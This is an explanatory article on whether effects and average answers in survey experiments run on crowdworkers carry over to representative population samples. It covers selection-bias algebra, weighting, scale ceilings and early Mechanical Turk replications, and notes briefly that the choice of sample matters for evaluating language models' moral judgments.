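# Whether effects found in crowdworker samples replicate in representative population samples

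## Crowdworker samples, population samples, effects and levels

A survey experiment randomly assigns each person to one of two or more versions of a questionnaire. Psychologists and political scientists use the method to find out what influences people's judgments. Over the past two decades they have run many of these experiments on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, because crowdworkers are cheap and quick to recruit. Crowdworkers are also younger, more educated and more liberal than the public, and researchers have long disagreed about what such experiments can show about other people. This question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some tests of language models compare a model's moral answers with those of crowdworkers.

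### An experiment on intended harm

An old question in ethics is whether it is worse to intend a harm than merely to foresee it. In a study of this question, everyone reads about an engineer who shuts a gate to stop water from drowning five workers in a mine. The five live, but a sixth worker dies. For half the readers, the gate turns the water into a side tunnel where the sixth worker is standing. The engineer knows this, but the death does nothing to help the five. For the other half, the engineer shuts the gate to sweep the sixth worker into a drain, because only a body in the drain will hold the water back. Each person then rates the engineer's act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

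Each version of the story is a condition. Suppose the average rating is 4.6 in the side-effect condition and 3.4 in the intended condition (the story and numbers are fictional). Each average is a level. A level can also be a percentage, such as the share of people who choose 5 or higher. The difference between the two levels, 1.2 points, is a contrast.

Random assignment is what allows a researcher to call this contrast an effect. For any person *i*, write Y_i(intended) for the rating that person would give after reading the intended version, and Y_i(side) for the rating after the side-effect version. The change in the story then shifts that person's answer by

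τ_i = Y_i(intended) − Y_i(side).

Nobody can observe τ_i, because each person reads only one version. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, so the difference between their average ratings is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, which is the mean of τ_i over everyone in the study. In the mine experiment the estimate is 3.4 − 4.6 = −1.2, so learning that the engineer intended the death lowers the rating by an estimated 1.2 points on average.

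An average effect of −1.2 could mean that every reader's score dropped by about 1.2 points, or that a third of readers dropped by about 3.6 points and the rest did not change. Variation in the effect between people is called effect heterogeneity. The average effect within one group, such as conservatives or people over 60, is called a subgroup effect.

### Where the people come from

For most of the years that researchers argued about crowdworkers, they meant workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk. Amazon opened it in 2005 and closed it for good on September 30, 2026, according to In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an essay by a former worker. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, people applied for an account with a name, an email address and a country of residence, and Amazon reviewed the application. Workers then chose tasks from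 a list, completed them and submitted the work. Whoever had posted a task had 30 days to approve the work and pay, or to reject it. A psychologist's moral survey appeared in the same list as jobs like tagging photographs and transcribing audio, and its respondents were the workers who happened to pick it.

Mechanical Turk grew to more than 500,000 workers in over 190 countries, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026). But Coppock and McClellan (2019), in *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, cite an estimate that only roughly 7,300 active workers were available to a given laboratory at any one time. They also report researchers' worry that many of these workers had become professional survey takers, and note that workers traded information about academic studies on web forums. Matching a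 sample to the census would not fix these problems, because they come from workers' experience with studies rather than their demographics.

Prolific, one of the competitors that took over MTurk's business, controls entry more tightly. According to *Get paid to change the world*, its page for prospective participants, people join a waitlist and, after accepting an invitation, verify their identity and complete a short practice task before choosing studies from a dashboard. Prolific invites people based on the demographic groups and expertise researchers currently want, not in the order they joined, so some wait hours and others months.

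Prolific's *Get authentic data for your research in hours, not weeks* advertises a pool of more than 300,000 people and offers researchers quotas and "representative samples" drawn from it. Quotas set how many people of each kind a study takes, such as women or people over 60, so that the sample matches the census on those traits. But everyone in the sample has volunteered for paid online tasks, so the sample may still differ from the population on anything the quotas don't cover, such as views on sacrificing one worker to save five.

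A population sample is one that researchers build to represent a whole population. The best kind is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. KnowledgePanel, a standing panel that the research company Ipsos runs in the United States, is of this type. People can join only by invitation, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel* page. Ipsos recruits from the Postal Service's list of residential addresses. According to its *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025), the company draws addresses at random, at higher rates for kinds of household that seldom join or soon drop out, and mails each one an invitation in English and Spanish with a dollar in cash. Interviewers telephone some of the households that do not reply. Households without internet access get a free tablet and data plan, so that the panel can include people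 whom online platforms miss.

The panel has about 60,000 members from about 52,000 households (Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*). A single study usually uses a few thousand of them, and Ipsos selects them using weighting, which counts some people more than others so that a group matches the population on measured traits. If young men make up 5 percent of a panel and 10 percent of the country, each young man gets a weight of two. Ipsos first weights the whole panel to census figures for age, education, race, income, region and several other traits. It then draws the study's sample so that members with larger weights have a larger chance of selection, and it weights the completed questionnaires again. Probability panels also have non-response. *Who's Left Out?* (Barlas and Thomas, 2021) reports that only 2,019 of 40,000 addresses,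 or 5 percent, joined KnowledgePanel in one 2019 recruitment wave, although the two Ipsos researchers found few differences between those households and the others.

Coopersmith and colleagues, who also work for Ipsos, checked the accuracy of samples from 2025 against large government surveys on matters such as housing, health insurance and volunteering. The average gap was between 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on how they drew and weighted the sample. No government survey provides a benchmark for moral questions such as the engineer in the mine. On these questions, a good probability sample usually gives the best available estimate of what the population thinks, and researchers who compare crowdworkers with "the public" are in practice comparing them with such a sample.

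### Fifteen thousand dollars or five hundred

Few researchers can pay for a probability sample themselves, so the US National Science Foundation funds Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS). Social scientists, many of them early in their careers, apply with a proposal for a short experiment. If TESS accepts the proposal, its staff help refine the questionnaire and a survey organisation administers it to a probability panel. The applicant has sole use of the data for a year, after which anyone can access them, according to NORC's *Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS)*.

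NORC, a survey research organisation in Chicago, has run TESS studies on its own panel, AmeriSpeak, since 2016, nearly 200 of them by its own count. AmeriSpeak also begins with a random draw of addresses. NORC's field staff have added homes missing from the postal list, which raises coverage of the population from 92 to 97 percent, and interviewers recruit some households in person. Earlier TESS studies ran on KnowledgePanel, then owned by the research company GfK, and supplied most of the original experiments that Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared with repetitions on MTurk. TESS is well suited to such comparisons because each study provides a result from a population sample that anyone can try to reproduce with the same questions and cheaper respondents.

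Crowdworker samples were also much cheaper. In 2015 Kevin Mullinix and colleagues, who had run a set of experiments on both kinds of sample, estimated that a TESS study cost about $15,000 and the same study on MTurk about $500. At those prices a researcher could run thirty experiments on crowdworkers for the price of one on a national panel, or run one, find a flaw in the wording and run it again the same week. Part of the saving came from low pay. In These Times cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of MTurk workers earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The prices and the platform are now historical, but they explain why so much of the evidence on how people judge moral scenarios comes from people who signed up to do online piecework.

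### Same effect, same average

Suppose a researcher gives the mine story to a population sample and gets average ratings of 3.9 for the side-effect version and 2.7 for the intended one. The effect is −1.2, the same as among crowdworkers, so it has replicated. But the levels differ. Crowdworkers rated the side-effect version 4.6, on the acceptable side of the scale's midpoint, while the population sample rated it just on the unacceptable side. A newspaper that reported the crowdworkers' average as the public's view would wrongly tell its readers that the public, on average, found the side-effect version acceptable.

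A level can also match when the effect does not. If the population sample gave 4.6 and 4.1, the first level would match the crowdworkers' exactly, but the effect would be less than half as large. Samples that match in both conditions must show the same effect, because the effect is the difference between the two levels. But samples can show the same effect without matching in either condition. Whether an experiment yields the same effect in another sample is therefore a separate question from whether a sample's average answer matches the population's. "Are crowdworkers representative?" combines the two questions, and much of the disagreement over MTurk comes from people answering different ones.

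Survey researchers have made a similar distinction for some time. In a 2013 report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which Coppock and McClellan take as their starting point, the standard for a sample is whether it is fit for its purpose. Describing a population calls for a probability sample, but studying how variables relate to one another, as experiments do, may not.

Coppock and McClellan distinguish the sample average treatment effect, which is the mean of τ_i over the people in the study, from the population average treatment effect, which is the same mean over everyone in the population. Random assignment lets a study estimate the first. They note that the two have often been close in past survey experiments, but they think a sample effect can be worth having even when the two differ or have opposite signs, as long as the theory under test applies to the people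 in the sample. For example, an experiment on the influence of an English newspaper article would be pointless with readers who know only French. Coppock and McClellan think few theories in social science exclude adult Americans who take online surveys, though a theory about digital literacy might.

For the mine experiment this is mostly persuasive. If the claim is that human beings treat intended harm as worse than foreseen harm, crowdworkers are human beings, and an effect of zero among them would count heavily against it. But finding an effect among crowdworkers doesn't establish the general claim. If the effect vanished among older or more religious people, the claim would be false, and a crowdworker experiment with too few of them would not have revealed this. The experiment gives even weaker support to a claim about how much the wording would change the American public's judgments,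 because that claim is about the population effect, and its truth depends on how much the effect differs between people who take paid surveys and people who do not.

### People as the measure of a model

Researchers who test the moral judgment of a language model such as ChatGPT usually give it scenarios that people have already rated and ask it to rate them on the same scale. The people's ratings are the human reference. One way to score the model is by absolute agreement, meaning how close its ratings are to the human ones. A model that rated the two mine stories 4.6 and 3.4 would match the fictional crowdworkers exactly but miss the fictional population sample by 0.7 on each story. Another way is to check whether the model's rating falls about as much as people's ratings do when the harm becomes intended. In that case the human reference is an effect, and how much the choice of sample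 matters depends on whether different people respond to the change alike.

How far do the effects and levels that researchers measure in crowdworkers carry over to the whole population? And which evaluations of a model's moral judgment would give a different result if the human answers had come from other people?

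## Why a difference between conditions can transfer when an average does not

In the mine example, crowdworkers and the public gave different average ratings but showed the same effect. Some algebra shows when this will happen.

### The error in an average

Give every person *i* in the population an answer Y_i, which may be a rating or, for a yes-or-no question, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let S_i be 1 if the person takes part in the study and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of the population that takes part. The sample mean is the sum of the participants' answers divided by the number of participants. Dividing both by the size of the population turns this into mean(S × Y) / p, so

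sample mean − population mean = [mean(S × Y) − p × mean(Y)] / p = Cov(S, Y) / p.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of S and Y, because p is itself the mean of S. It is positive when people with higher answers are more likely to take part. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations (SDs), and the SD of S is √(p(1 − p)), so the same error is

corr(S, Y) × SD(Y) × √((1 − p) / p).

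The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived this formula in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). It holds exactly for any sample, no matter how people came to be in it, as long as their recorded answers are accurate.

In a crowdworker study, p is tiny, so the last factor is very large. It is 500 if 1,000 workers represent 250 million adults. On a question that splits the country evenly, SD(Y) is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.0004 between taking part and saying yes produces an error of 10 percentage points. Random selection from a population of that size would typically keep the correlation near 0.00006 and the error near 1.6 points, the usual sampling error for a survey of 1,000 people.

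Meng used a large online survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate one such correlation, between reporting one's voting plans and planning to vote for Donald Trump, at about −0.005. With that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those of a simple random sample of 400. Recruiting more people of the same kind does not reduce the error. If liberals are twice as likely as conservatives to join at every sample size, the covariance grows in proportion to p and the error stays the same.

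### The error in an effect

Nothing in the derivation requires Y to be an answer. Meng allows any number that one can compute from a person's characteristics, and one such number is τ_i, the amount by which an experimental change shifts person *i*'s answer. Putting τ in place of Y gives

average effect in the sample − average effect in the population = corr(S, τ) × SD(τ) × √((1 − p) / p).

This is the error that would remain in an experiment large enough to estimate the sample's own effect perfectly. It is zero if the change shifts everyone's answer equally, because SD(τ) is then zero, or if taking part is unrelated to how much a person's answer shifts. Either can be true even when participants give very unusual answers in every condition.

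τ is the difference between a person's answers in two conditions, so Cov(S, τ) is the difference between the covariances of S with each answer. The error in the estimated effect is therefore the error in one condition's average minus the error in the other's. If crowdworkers' acceptance is 9 points too high in both conditions, the errors cancel.

Imai, King and Stuart (2008) write the error another way in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*. With n people in the sample and N in the population, the population effect minus the sample effect equals (N − n)/N times the difference between the effect among non-participants and the effect among participants. For 1,000 crowdworkers in a country of 250 million adults, (N − n)/N is practically 1, so the error is practically equal to that difference.

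In a fictional example, liberals make up 40 percent of a population and 70 percent of a crowdworker sample, and everyone else is conservative. Crowdworkers answer like other people with the same politics. A story describes an act that 70 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives find acceptable. One change to the story lowers acceptance by 20 points in both groups, and another lowers it by 25 points among liberals and 10 among conservatives.

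| Percent who accept the act | Liberals | Conservatives | Population | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 70 | 40 | 52 | 61 |
| After the even change | 50 | 20 | 32 | 41 |
| After the uneven change | 45 | 30 | 36 | 40.5 |

Crowdworkers overstate average acceptance of the original story by 9 points because their share of liberals is 30 percentage points too high and liberals' acceptance is 30 points higher than conservatives' (0.30 × 30 = 9). The even change, which lowers acceptance equally in both groups, has an effect of −20 points in both samples, although the crowdworkers' average is still 9 points too high. The uneven change, which lowers acceptance by 15 points more among liberals than conservatives, has an effect of −16 points in the population and −20.5 among crowdworkers. The extra liberals in the crowdworker sample account for this 4.5-point error (0.30 × 15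 = 4.5).

In this example, an unrepresentative sample can give the wrong size for an effect, but it can give the wrong direction only if liberals and conservatives respond in opposite directions, because the average effect in any mixture of the two groups lies between their separate effects. If a change lowered acceptance by 20 points among liberals and raised it by 20 among conservatives, the average effect would be −8 points among crowdworkers and +4 in the population.

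Effects can also vary a great deal between people without making a sample's estimate wrong. Suppose a change lowers acceptance by 30 points among women and has no effect among men, and that politics makes no difference for either group. Any sample that is half women will show an average drop of 15 points, however many liberals it contains.

On a yes-or-no question, where answers are coded 1 or 0, an average effect of −20 points requires at least a fifth of people to switch from yes to no while others don't change. The standard deviation of the effect across people, SD(τ), is then at least 0.4. The standard deviation of the answers, SD(Y), is at most 0.5, so the effect varies between people nearly as much as the answers do. The effect can therefore transfer better than the average answer only if it is less correlated with being a crowdworker, meaning that people who switch are about as common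 among crowdworkers as elsewhere. On a rating scale, the effect could be the same for everyone, such as a drop of one point.

Coppock and colleagues consider two explanations for why researchers had found similar average effects on MTurk and in national samples. Either effects hardly vary between people, or they vary in ways that have little to do with who joins a sample. They favour low variation, based on the effects in subgroups. For a yes-or-no question, low variation can only mean that different kinds of people have similar average effects.

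### Two scenarios with the same unrepresentative sample

Alexander Coppock's *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (2018) diagrams the two possibilities side by side. In the diagram, each person has an unobserved characteristic, U, that is related to both their willingness to join survey experiments and their political attitudes. People with more U give lower answers without the treatment. A convenience sample, made up of whoever is easy to recruit, covers only part of the range of U, so its untreated average differs from the population's.

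In one scenario, the treatment effect rises with U, and the sample's average effect differs from the population's. In the other, the effect is the same at every value of U, and the two averages match. The untreated answers are identical in both scenarios, so a researcher who compares only the baseline attitudes of crowdworkers and the public cannot tell which scenario applies.

This weakens the common objection that crowdworkers are too unlike the public for experiments on them to be informative. If MTurk workers are unusually liberal, their average political opinions are a poor guide to the public's. But to cast doubt on an experiment, a critic also needs a reason to think that liberals and conservatives respond differently to its treatment. Coppock concludes that disputes over convenience samples should be about rival theories of how effects vary, and that demographic differences alone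 are not enough to dismiss a result.

A sample can get the average right and still get the difference between conditions wrong. Suppose half of liberals and half of conservatives accept an act in the control condition. A sample with far too many liberals will still give the right acceptance rate for that condition, but it will overestimate the effect of the treatment if liberals respond to it more strongly.

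Coppock adds that when effects vary with U, the population's average effect is also a poor guide to the effect among crowdworkers. On this view, an experiment on a population sample deserves special status only if the researcher wants to know the effect in that population, for example how the American public would react.

### What weighting can repair

Weighting can correct the estimated effect if researchers measured the trait that causes the problem. In the uneven example, they can estimate the effect separately among liberal and conservative crowdworkers, then combine the two estimates using each group's share of the population. This method, called post-stratification, gives 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16, which matches the effect in the population. Counting each conservative crowdworker 3.5 times as much as each liberal one gives the same result.

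Correcting an average requires adjusting for every trait related to both whether people take part and how they answer, but correcting a difference between conditions requires adjusting only for traits related to both whether people take part and how much the change in conditions affects their answers. If the change shifts everyone's answers equally, the sample gives the right effect without any adjustment for politics, even when politics strongly predicts the answers. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for medical trials in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. To apply a difference in risk to a new population, researchers must adjust for traits that alter the treatment's effect and are more common in one population than the other, but not for traits that alter only the baseline risk.

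Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured. Suppose conservatives who do paid surveys respond to the uneven change by 10 points, but conservatives in general respond by only 4. Workers' experience with academic studies could produce such a gap. The population effect is then a drop of 12.4 points. Weighting the crowdworkers by politics moves the estimate from 20.5 to 16, which removes more than half of the error, but researchers could not detect the remaining 3.6 points from the crowdworkers' answers alone.

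Imai and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting the error into a part due to observed traits and a part due to unobserved ones. Weighting can remove the observed part, but it affects the unobserved part only to the extent that unobserved traits are correlated with observed ones.

*Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) gives an example from a set of US experiments on job training. Access to training raised women's earnings by about $1,100 at the site in Omaha, Nebraska. Weighting the Omaha women to resemble those at 15 other sites changed the estimate to $1,360. The weights used schooling, past earnings and several other traits, but not motivation, which the original researchers had suspected of making a difference. If motivated women also tend to have more schooling and higher past earnings, the weights already correct for part of the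 omission. Huang shows that the remaining bias depends on how unbalanced the omitted trait is after weighting, how closely the resulting errors in the weights correlate with the training's effect on each person, and how much those effects vary. Researchers can't observe all of this, so Huang's method calculates how strong an omitted trait would have to be to change a study's conclusion.

Weighting can also increase error. In Meng's formula for weighted averages, uneven weights enlarge the error unless they also reduce the correlation between taking part and the quantity of interest. With the political weights in the example, the enlargement is about 20 percent, so the weights have to cut the correlation by about a sixth to offset it.

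Researchers can judge the risk by estimating how much of the variation in effects the measured traits explain. If they explain little, *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) advises caution in using those traits to extrapolate. The unexplained variation causes no error if it is unrelated to who takes part, but the data cannot confirm this. *Worth Weighting*, an article on weights in survey experiments, gives a stronger warning, describing population inferences from convenience samples such as MTurk as "rather tenuous".

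### The same effect in one unit and a different effect in another

The effects so far have been differences in percentage points or rating points, but whether two groups show the same effect can depend on the unit. Many researchers analyse yes-or-no answers with odds, the share who say yes divided by the share who say no. A rise from 50 to 70 percent takes the odds from 1 to 2.33, so the odds ratio is 2.33. In a group that starts at 90 percent, the same odds ratio takes the odds from 9 to 21, or about 95.5 percent. The effect is the same in both groups when measured as an odds ratio, but it is 20 percentage points in the first group and about 5.5 in the second.

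A rate that starts at 90 percent cannot rise by 20 percentage points, so Colnet and colleagues' result that baseline traits can be ignored holds for yes-or-no outcomes only at some baseline levels.

The odds calculation also fits a simple account of how people answer. In this account, each person leans towards or away from accepting an act by some amount, and says yes if the lean passes a threshold. Mitigating details shift everyone towards acceptance by the same amount. Many people cross the threshold if half the group starts below it, but few can if nine in ten are already above it. This shortage of people left to cross is called a ceiling effect, and the equivalent at the bottom of a scale is a floor effect.

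Rating scales have ceilings, so a reader who already gives an act 7 out of 7 cannot report liking it more. Psychologists Julia Rohrer and Ruben Arslan show the consequence with simulated data in *Issues With Interactions* (2021). In their simulation, a predictor has the same influence on two groups, but one group's answers bunch up near the top of the scale. An ordinary regression then finds a weaker influence in that group. The difference disappears when the statistical model allows for opinions beyond the end of the scale.

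An error in crowdworkers' starting level can therefore become an error in the estimated effect. Suppose a change multiplies the odds of acceptance by 2.33 in both samples. If the population starts at 52 percent and the crowdworkers at 61, as in the earlier example, acceptance would rise by 19.7 points in the population and 17.5 among crowdworkers, a difference few experiments could detect. But if the population started at 80 percent and the crowdworkers at 92, the rises would be 10.3 and 4.4 points. The effect would appear less than half as large among crowdworkers, even though the change multiplied the odds equally in both samples. Before concluding that two samples respond differently, a researcher should check whether either one started near an end of the scale.

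The choice of unit can even reverse which group seems to respond more. In another simulation by Rohrer and Arslan, a mentoring programme reduces the share of employees who quit from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site staff. The effect is larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff as a proportion of those who would have quit (76 percent against 30) and in terms of odds. Both comparisons are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points. So should a researcher who wants to know how many people would change their verdict on an act, but one who wants to know how heavily intention weighs in people's judgment may need a model of their underlying tendency to judge one way or the other.

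Using odds ratios does not always help, because a sample's overall odds ratio may not be an average of its subgroups' odds ratios. In a hypothetical drug trial that Colnet and colleagues describe, the odds ratio is about 0.17 for women and for men separately, but 0.26 for everyone together. Two samples with different mixtures of people can therefore have different overall odds ratios even when every subgroup has the same one. A difference in points is always the average of the subgroup differences, weighted by each group's share, so points are the better unit for comparing samples when neither is close to a ceiling or floor.

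The same change in ratings can be a different number of standard deviations (SDs) in two samples if ratings vary more in one than in the other. A drop of 1.2 rating points is 0.8 SDs in a sample with an SD of 1.5, but 0.6 SDs in a sample with an SD of 2. Coppock avoided this problem by dividing the results of each original study and its replications by the same SD, that of the original control group.

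Some differences in how groups respond to a change do not depend on the scale used to measure them. If a change makes liberals more accepting and conservatives less so, no rescaling that keeps the percentages in the same order can make the two groups' responses match. If both groups move in the same direction by different amounts, rescaling can often remove the difference. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, therefore warn against drawing firm conclusions about mental processes from differences that rescaling can remove.

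### Contrasts between scenarios

Studies of moral judgment often compare whole scenarios, such as a white lie, a mercy killing and the theft of a wallet, as well as versions of one story. Whole scenarios differ in more than one feature, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference between two ratings. But we can still take the difference between each person's two ratings, and the selection formula applies to that difference as it does to τ. The error in the average difference is the error in one scenario's average rating minus the error in the other's.

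A hypothetical population sample gives average ratings of 5.0 to the white lie, 4.4 to the mercy killing and 2.2 to the theft. If crowdworkers are half a point more lenient about everything, their averages are 5.5, 4.9 and 2.7. Every average is too high, but the differences between them and their ranking are unchanged. The two sets of averages also correlate perfectly, which matters when researchers use correlation to score a language model. If instead crowdworkers are a full point more lenient about mercy killing alone, perhaps because fewer of them are religious, their averages are 5.0, 5.4 and 2.2. Two of the three averages now match the population sample, but mercy killing ranks above the white lie.

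Crowdworkers might also use more of the scale than the population does. If each of their ratings were 1.5 times as far from the midpoint, the conditions would stay in the same order, but every difference between them would be 50 percent too large.

An unrepresentative sample is more likely to shift ratings by a similar amount for two versions of one story than for scenarios on different subjects. Someone who thinks that engineers should never sacrifice a worker will probably rate both versions of the mine story harshly, so a sample with too few such people will be too lenient about both. Strong religious objections to mercy killing would not similarly affect how someone rates the theft of a wallet. When researchers rank scenarios that mix contested subjects with ordinary dishonesty, the order can therefore change if too few of the raters are religious.

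## Early replications of classic experiments on Mechanical Turk

Social scientists considering MTurk around 2010 wondered whether people earning a few cents a task would take an experiment seriously. Workers might click at random, or open a second account and take the same survey twice. An obvious check was to rerun an experiment with a well-known result and see whether it replicated.

### One problem, six samples

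Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the most popular test case in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader chooses between two programmes. Half the readers learn that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other half learn that 400 people will die under A, while B has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Although the two versions describe the same outcomes, 72 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 22 percent did when they read about lives lost.

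Three teams gave the problem to MTurk workers. Paolacci, Chandler and Ipeirotis tested MTurk workers, students at a Midwestern university and visitors to online discussion boards in spring 2010. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser tested 213 workers in *The online laboratory* (2011), and Berinsky, Huber and Lenz tested 450 in *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (2012).

| Percent choosing the certain programme | Lives saved | Lives lost | Difference |
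|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's students | 72 | 22 | 50 |
| Midwestern students, 2010 | 71.9 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Discussion-board visitors, 2010 | 76.3 | 37.0 | 39.3 |
| MTurk, Paolacci's team | 82.4 | 44.7 | 37.7 |
| MTurk, Horton and colleagues | 69 | 41 | 28 |
| MTurk, Berinsky and colleagues | 74 | 38 | 36 |

The majority choice switched with the wording in all six samples. The effect was 28 to 38 points on MTurk, compared with 50 in the original 1981 study. The effect among Midwestern students in 2010 was also 10 points smaller than the original, so the gap between MTurk and the 1981 study may not be entirely because workers respond less to wording than students do.

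In Paolacci's samples, the effects were also similar where average responses differed. Workers chose the certain programme 10 to 12 percentage points more often than students in both conditions, so the effects were only 2 points apart. The same pattern appeared in a question closer to moral judgment, in which participants used a seven-point scale to rate a physician's decision to operate after learning that the operation had succeeded or failed. Success raised the rating by 0.80 points among workers and 0.77 among students, although workers rated the decision nearly 0.3 points higher than students in each condition.

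The results are this neat partly by luck. The published percentages and test statistic for the disease problem are consistent with a comparison of 72 workers, which gives the 38-point effect a margin of error of about 20 points either way. About 115 workers had finished the survey and passed an attention check, but the researchers excluded anyone who had done a task before, so more than a third of the workers seem to have already seen the disease problem by spring 2010.

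### Welfare, risk and the workers' politics

Berinsky and colleagues ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk that researchers had also run on national probability samples. This let them test whether workers respond like the public, which comparisons with students cannot show.

One of the replicated experiments comes from the General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of American adults. Since the 1980s, its interviewers have asked some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor", phrases that policy experts take to mean the same thing. In the surveys of 1984 to 1986, 20 to 25 percent answered "too little" for welfare and 63 to 65 percent for assistance to the poor. Berinsky and colleagues put the two versions to 329 MTurk workers and got 17 and 55 percent, an effect of 38 points. In the 2010 General Social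 Survey, the figures were 24 and 68 percent, an effect of 44 points. The workers' percentages were 7 and 13 points lower than the survey's, but the effect was only 6 points smaller, a gap that chance alone could easily produce with 329 people.

The direction of the errors is odd, because the workers were more liberal than the public and one would expect liberals to want more spending on the poor. On a seven-point scale where 7 is strongly conservative, the workers averaged 3.39 and respondents to the 2008 American National Election Studies, another national face-to-face survey, averaged 4.24. Their party loyalties were closer to the public's, at 3.48 against 3.70 on a scale where 7 is a strong Republican. The workers were not consistently more liberal on particular policies. Only 16 percent favoured a constitutional ban on gay marriage, against 31 percent of a high-quality internet panel.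 But they were slightly less likely than the national sample to support universal health care (48 percent against 51), and much less likely to support a prescription drug benefit for the elderly (64 against 80). Some of these differences may come from the workers' youth or from the two years between the surveys. Whatever the cause, the sample's liberal lean was not enough to predict the direction of its error on a given policy.

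Berinsky and colleagues also checked whether the welfare wording affected some groups more than others. They found no reliable differences by sex, education or race, and no sign that these differences varied between MTurk and the national survey. These results offer only limited reassurance, because Black respondents made up 4.4 percent of the workers, which would be about 14 people in an experiment of this size. The published tests also left out age and ideology, two of the traits on which the workers differed most from the public.

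The other experiment with a national benchmark came from a 2010 article by the political scientists Cindy Kam and Elizabeth Simas. They gave a version of the disease problem and a questionnaire on willingness to take risks to 752 people from a probability panel. Berinsky and colleagues repeated the experiment word for word with 699 MTurk workers. Both teams used a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of influences into a probability. The weight on the lives-lost wording was 1.07 in the national sample and 1.18 on MTurk. For someone in the middle of the risk scale, these models imply that the wording raised the chance of choosing the risky programme from 33 to 73 percent in the national sample and from 25 to 69 percent on MTurk. In both samples, people who were more willing to take risks chose the risky programme more often.

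This is the best evidence in the article, since the study was recent, the materials were identical and the benchmark was a probability sample. It is weaker evidence about effect heterogeneity. Kam and Simas also tested whether the effect of the wording depended on people's taste for risk. The estimate was 0.02 in their sample and −0.45 on MTurk, with standard errors of about 0.6 in both, so both estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did.

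In *Comparing Data Characteristics and Results of an Online Factorial Survey*, Weinberg, Freese and McElhattan (2014) ran three vignette experiments, which vary the details of a short story, on both MTurk and Knowledge Networks, a panel built from a population sample, rather than relying on earlier results. The two samples differed most in age, but the experiments' results were very similar, and more so when the analysis adjusted for demographic differences. The crowdworkers' data were, if anything, of slightly better quality.

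### Comparing answers instead of effects

Two early studies directly compared levels of behavior across samples. In one, Horton and colleagues had 155 workers and 30 people at Harvard play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. On MTurk, each player received 70 cents if both cooperated and 30 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player received a dollar and the other got nothing. The stakes at Harvard were ten times higher. Forty-seven percent of workers and 37 percent of the Harvard group cooperated, a difference that was not statistically significant.

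With 30 people in the laboratory, though, only a gap of nearly 20 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant. Horton and colleagues put more weight on the 74 workers who answered all five questions about the payoffs correctly, of whom 39 percent cooperated. That is close to the laboratory's 37 percent, but only the workers took the comprehension test, so the comparison is between screened workers and unscreened laboratory subjects.

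In the other study, *Comparing the Similarity of Responses Received from Studies in Amazon’s Mechanical Turk*, Bartneck, Duenser and colleagues (2015) asked people to pick one of six emotions for each of 94 LEGO figures' faces. Workers recruited through MTurk, students on a New Zealand campus and members of LEGO forums all filled in the same online questionnaire. A statistical model that allowed MTurk workers a different pattern of answers fitted far better than one that treated all three groups alike. But charts of how often each group chose each emotion looked much the same, and the researchers concluded that the difference was too small to matter in practice.

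The charts add up answers across all 94 LEGO faces, so groups can have matching totals while disagreeing about individual faces. If one group calls the first face angry and the second happy, and another group does the reverse, both report one angry face and one happy one. The MTurk workers' answers strongly contradicted the students' on 33 of the 94 faces and the forum members' on 28, while the students and forum members strongly contradicted each other on only 4. A researcher who wanted to know which emotions LEGO faces mostly show could have used any of the groups, but one who needed the right label for a particular face would have had to consider which group supplied it. Payment and country also differed between the groups, so the study cannot show whether the workers' answers differed because they were MTurk workers. It also had no population sample, so it cannot show whose labels were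 closest to the public's.

### What a famous effect can test

Replicating a well-known effect on MTurk rules out the worst fear about the platform, that workers click at random. Random clicking could not have produced the reversal of choices in the disease problem. Other evidence suggested that workers were paying attention. In one study that Berinsky and colleagues describe, 60 percent of workers could identify the political office of a person in a story they had just read, compared with 49 and 46 percent on two commercial panels.

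Large effects can be detected even in poor data. If a third of participants answered at random, a 50-point effect would shrink to about 33 points and still be easy to detect. With 450 people, even a true effect of 15 points, less than a third of the original, would have been statistically significant about nine times in ten. For most of these experiments, a successful replication therefore shows only that the effect was present and in the expected direction. Evidence about its size in the population comes only from the few comparisons with a national sample.

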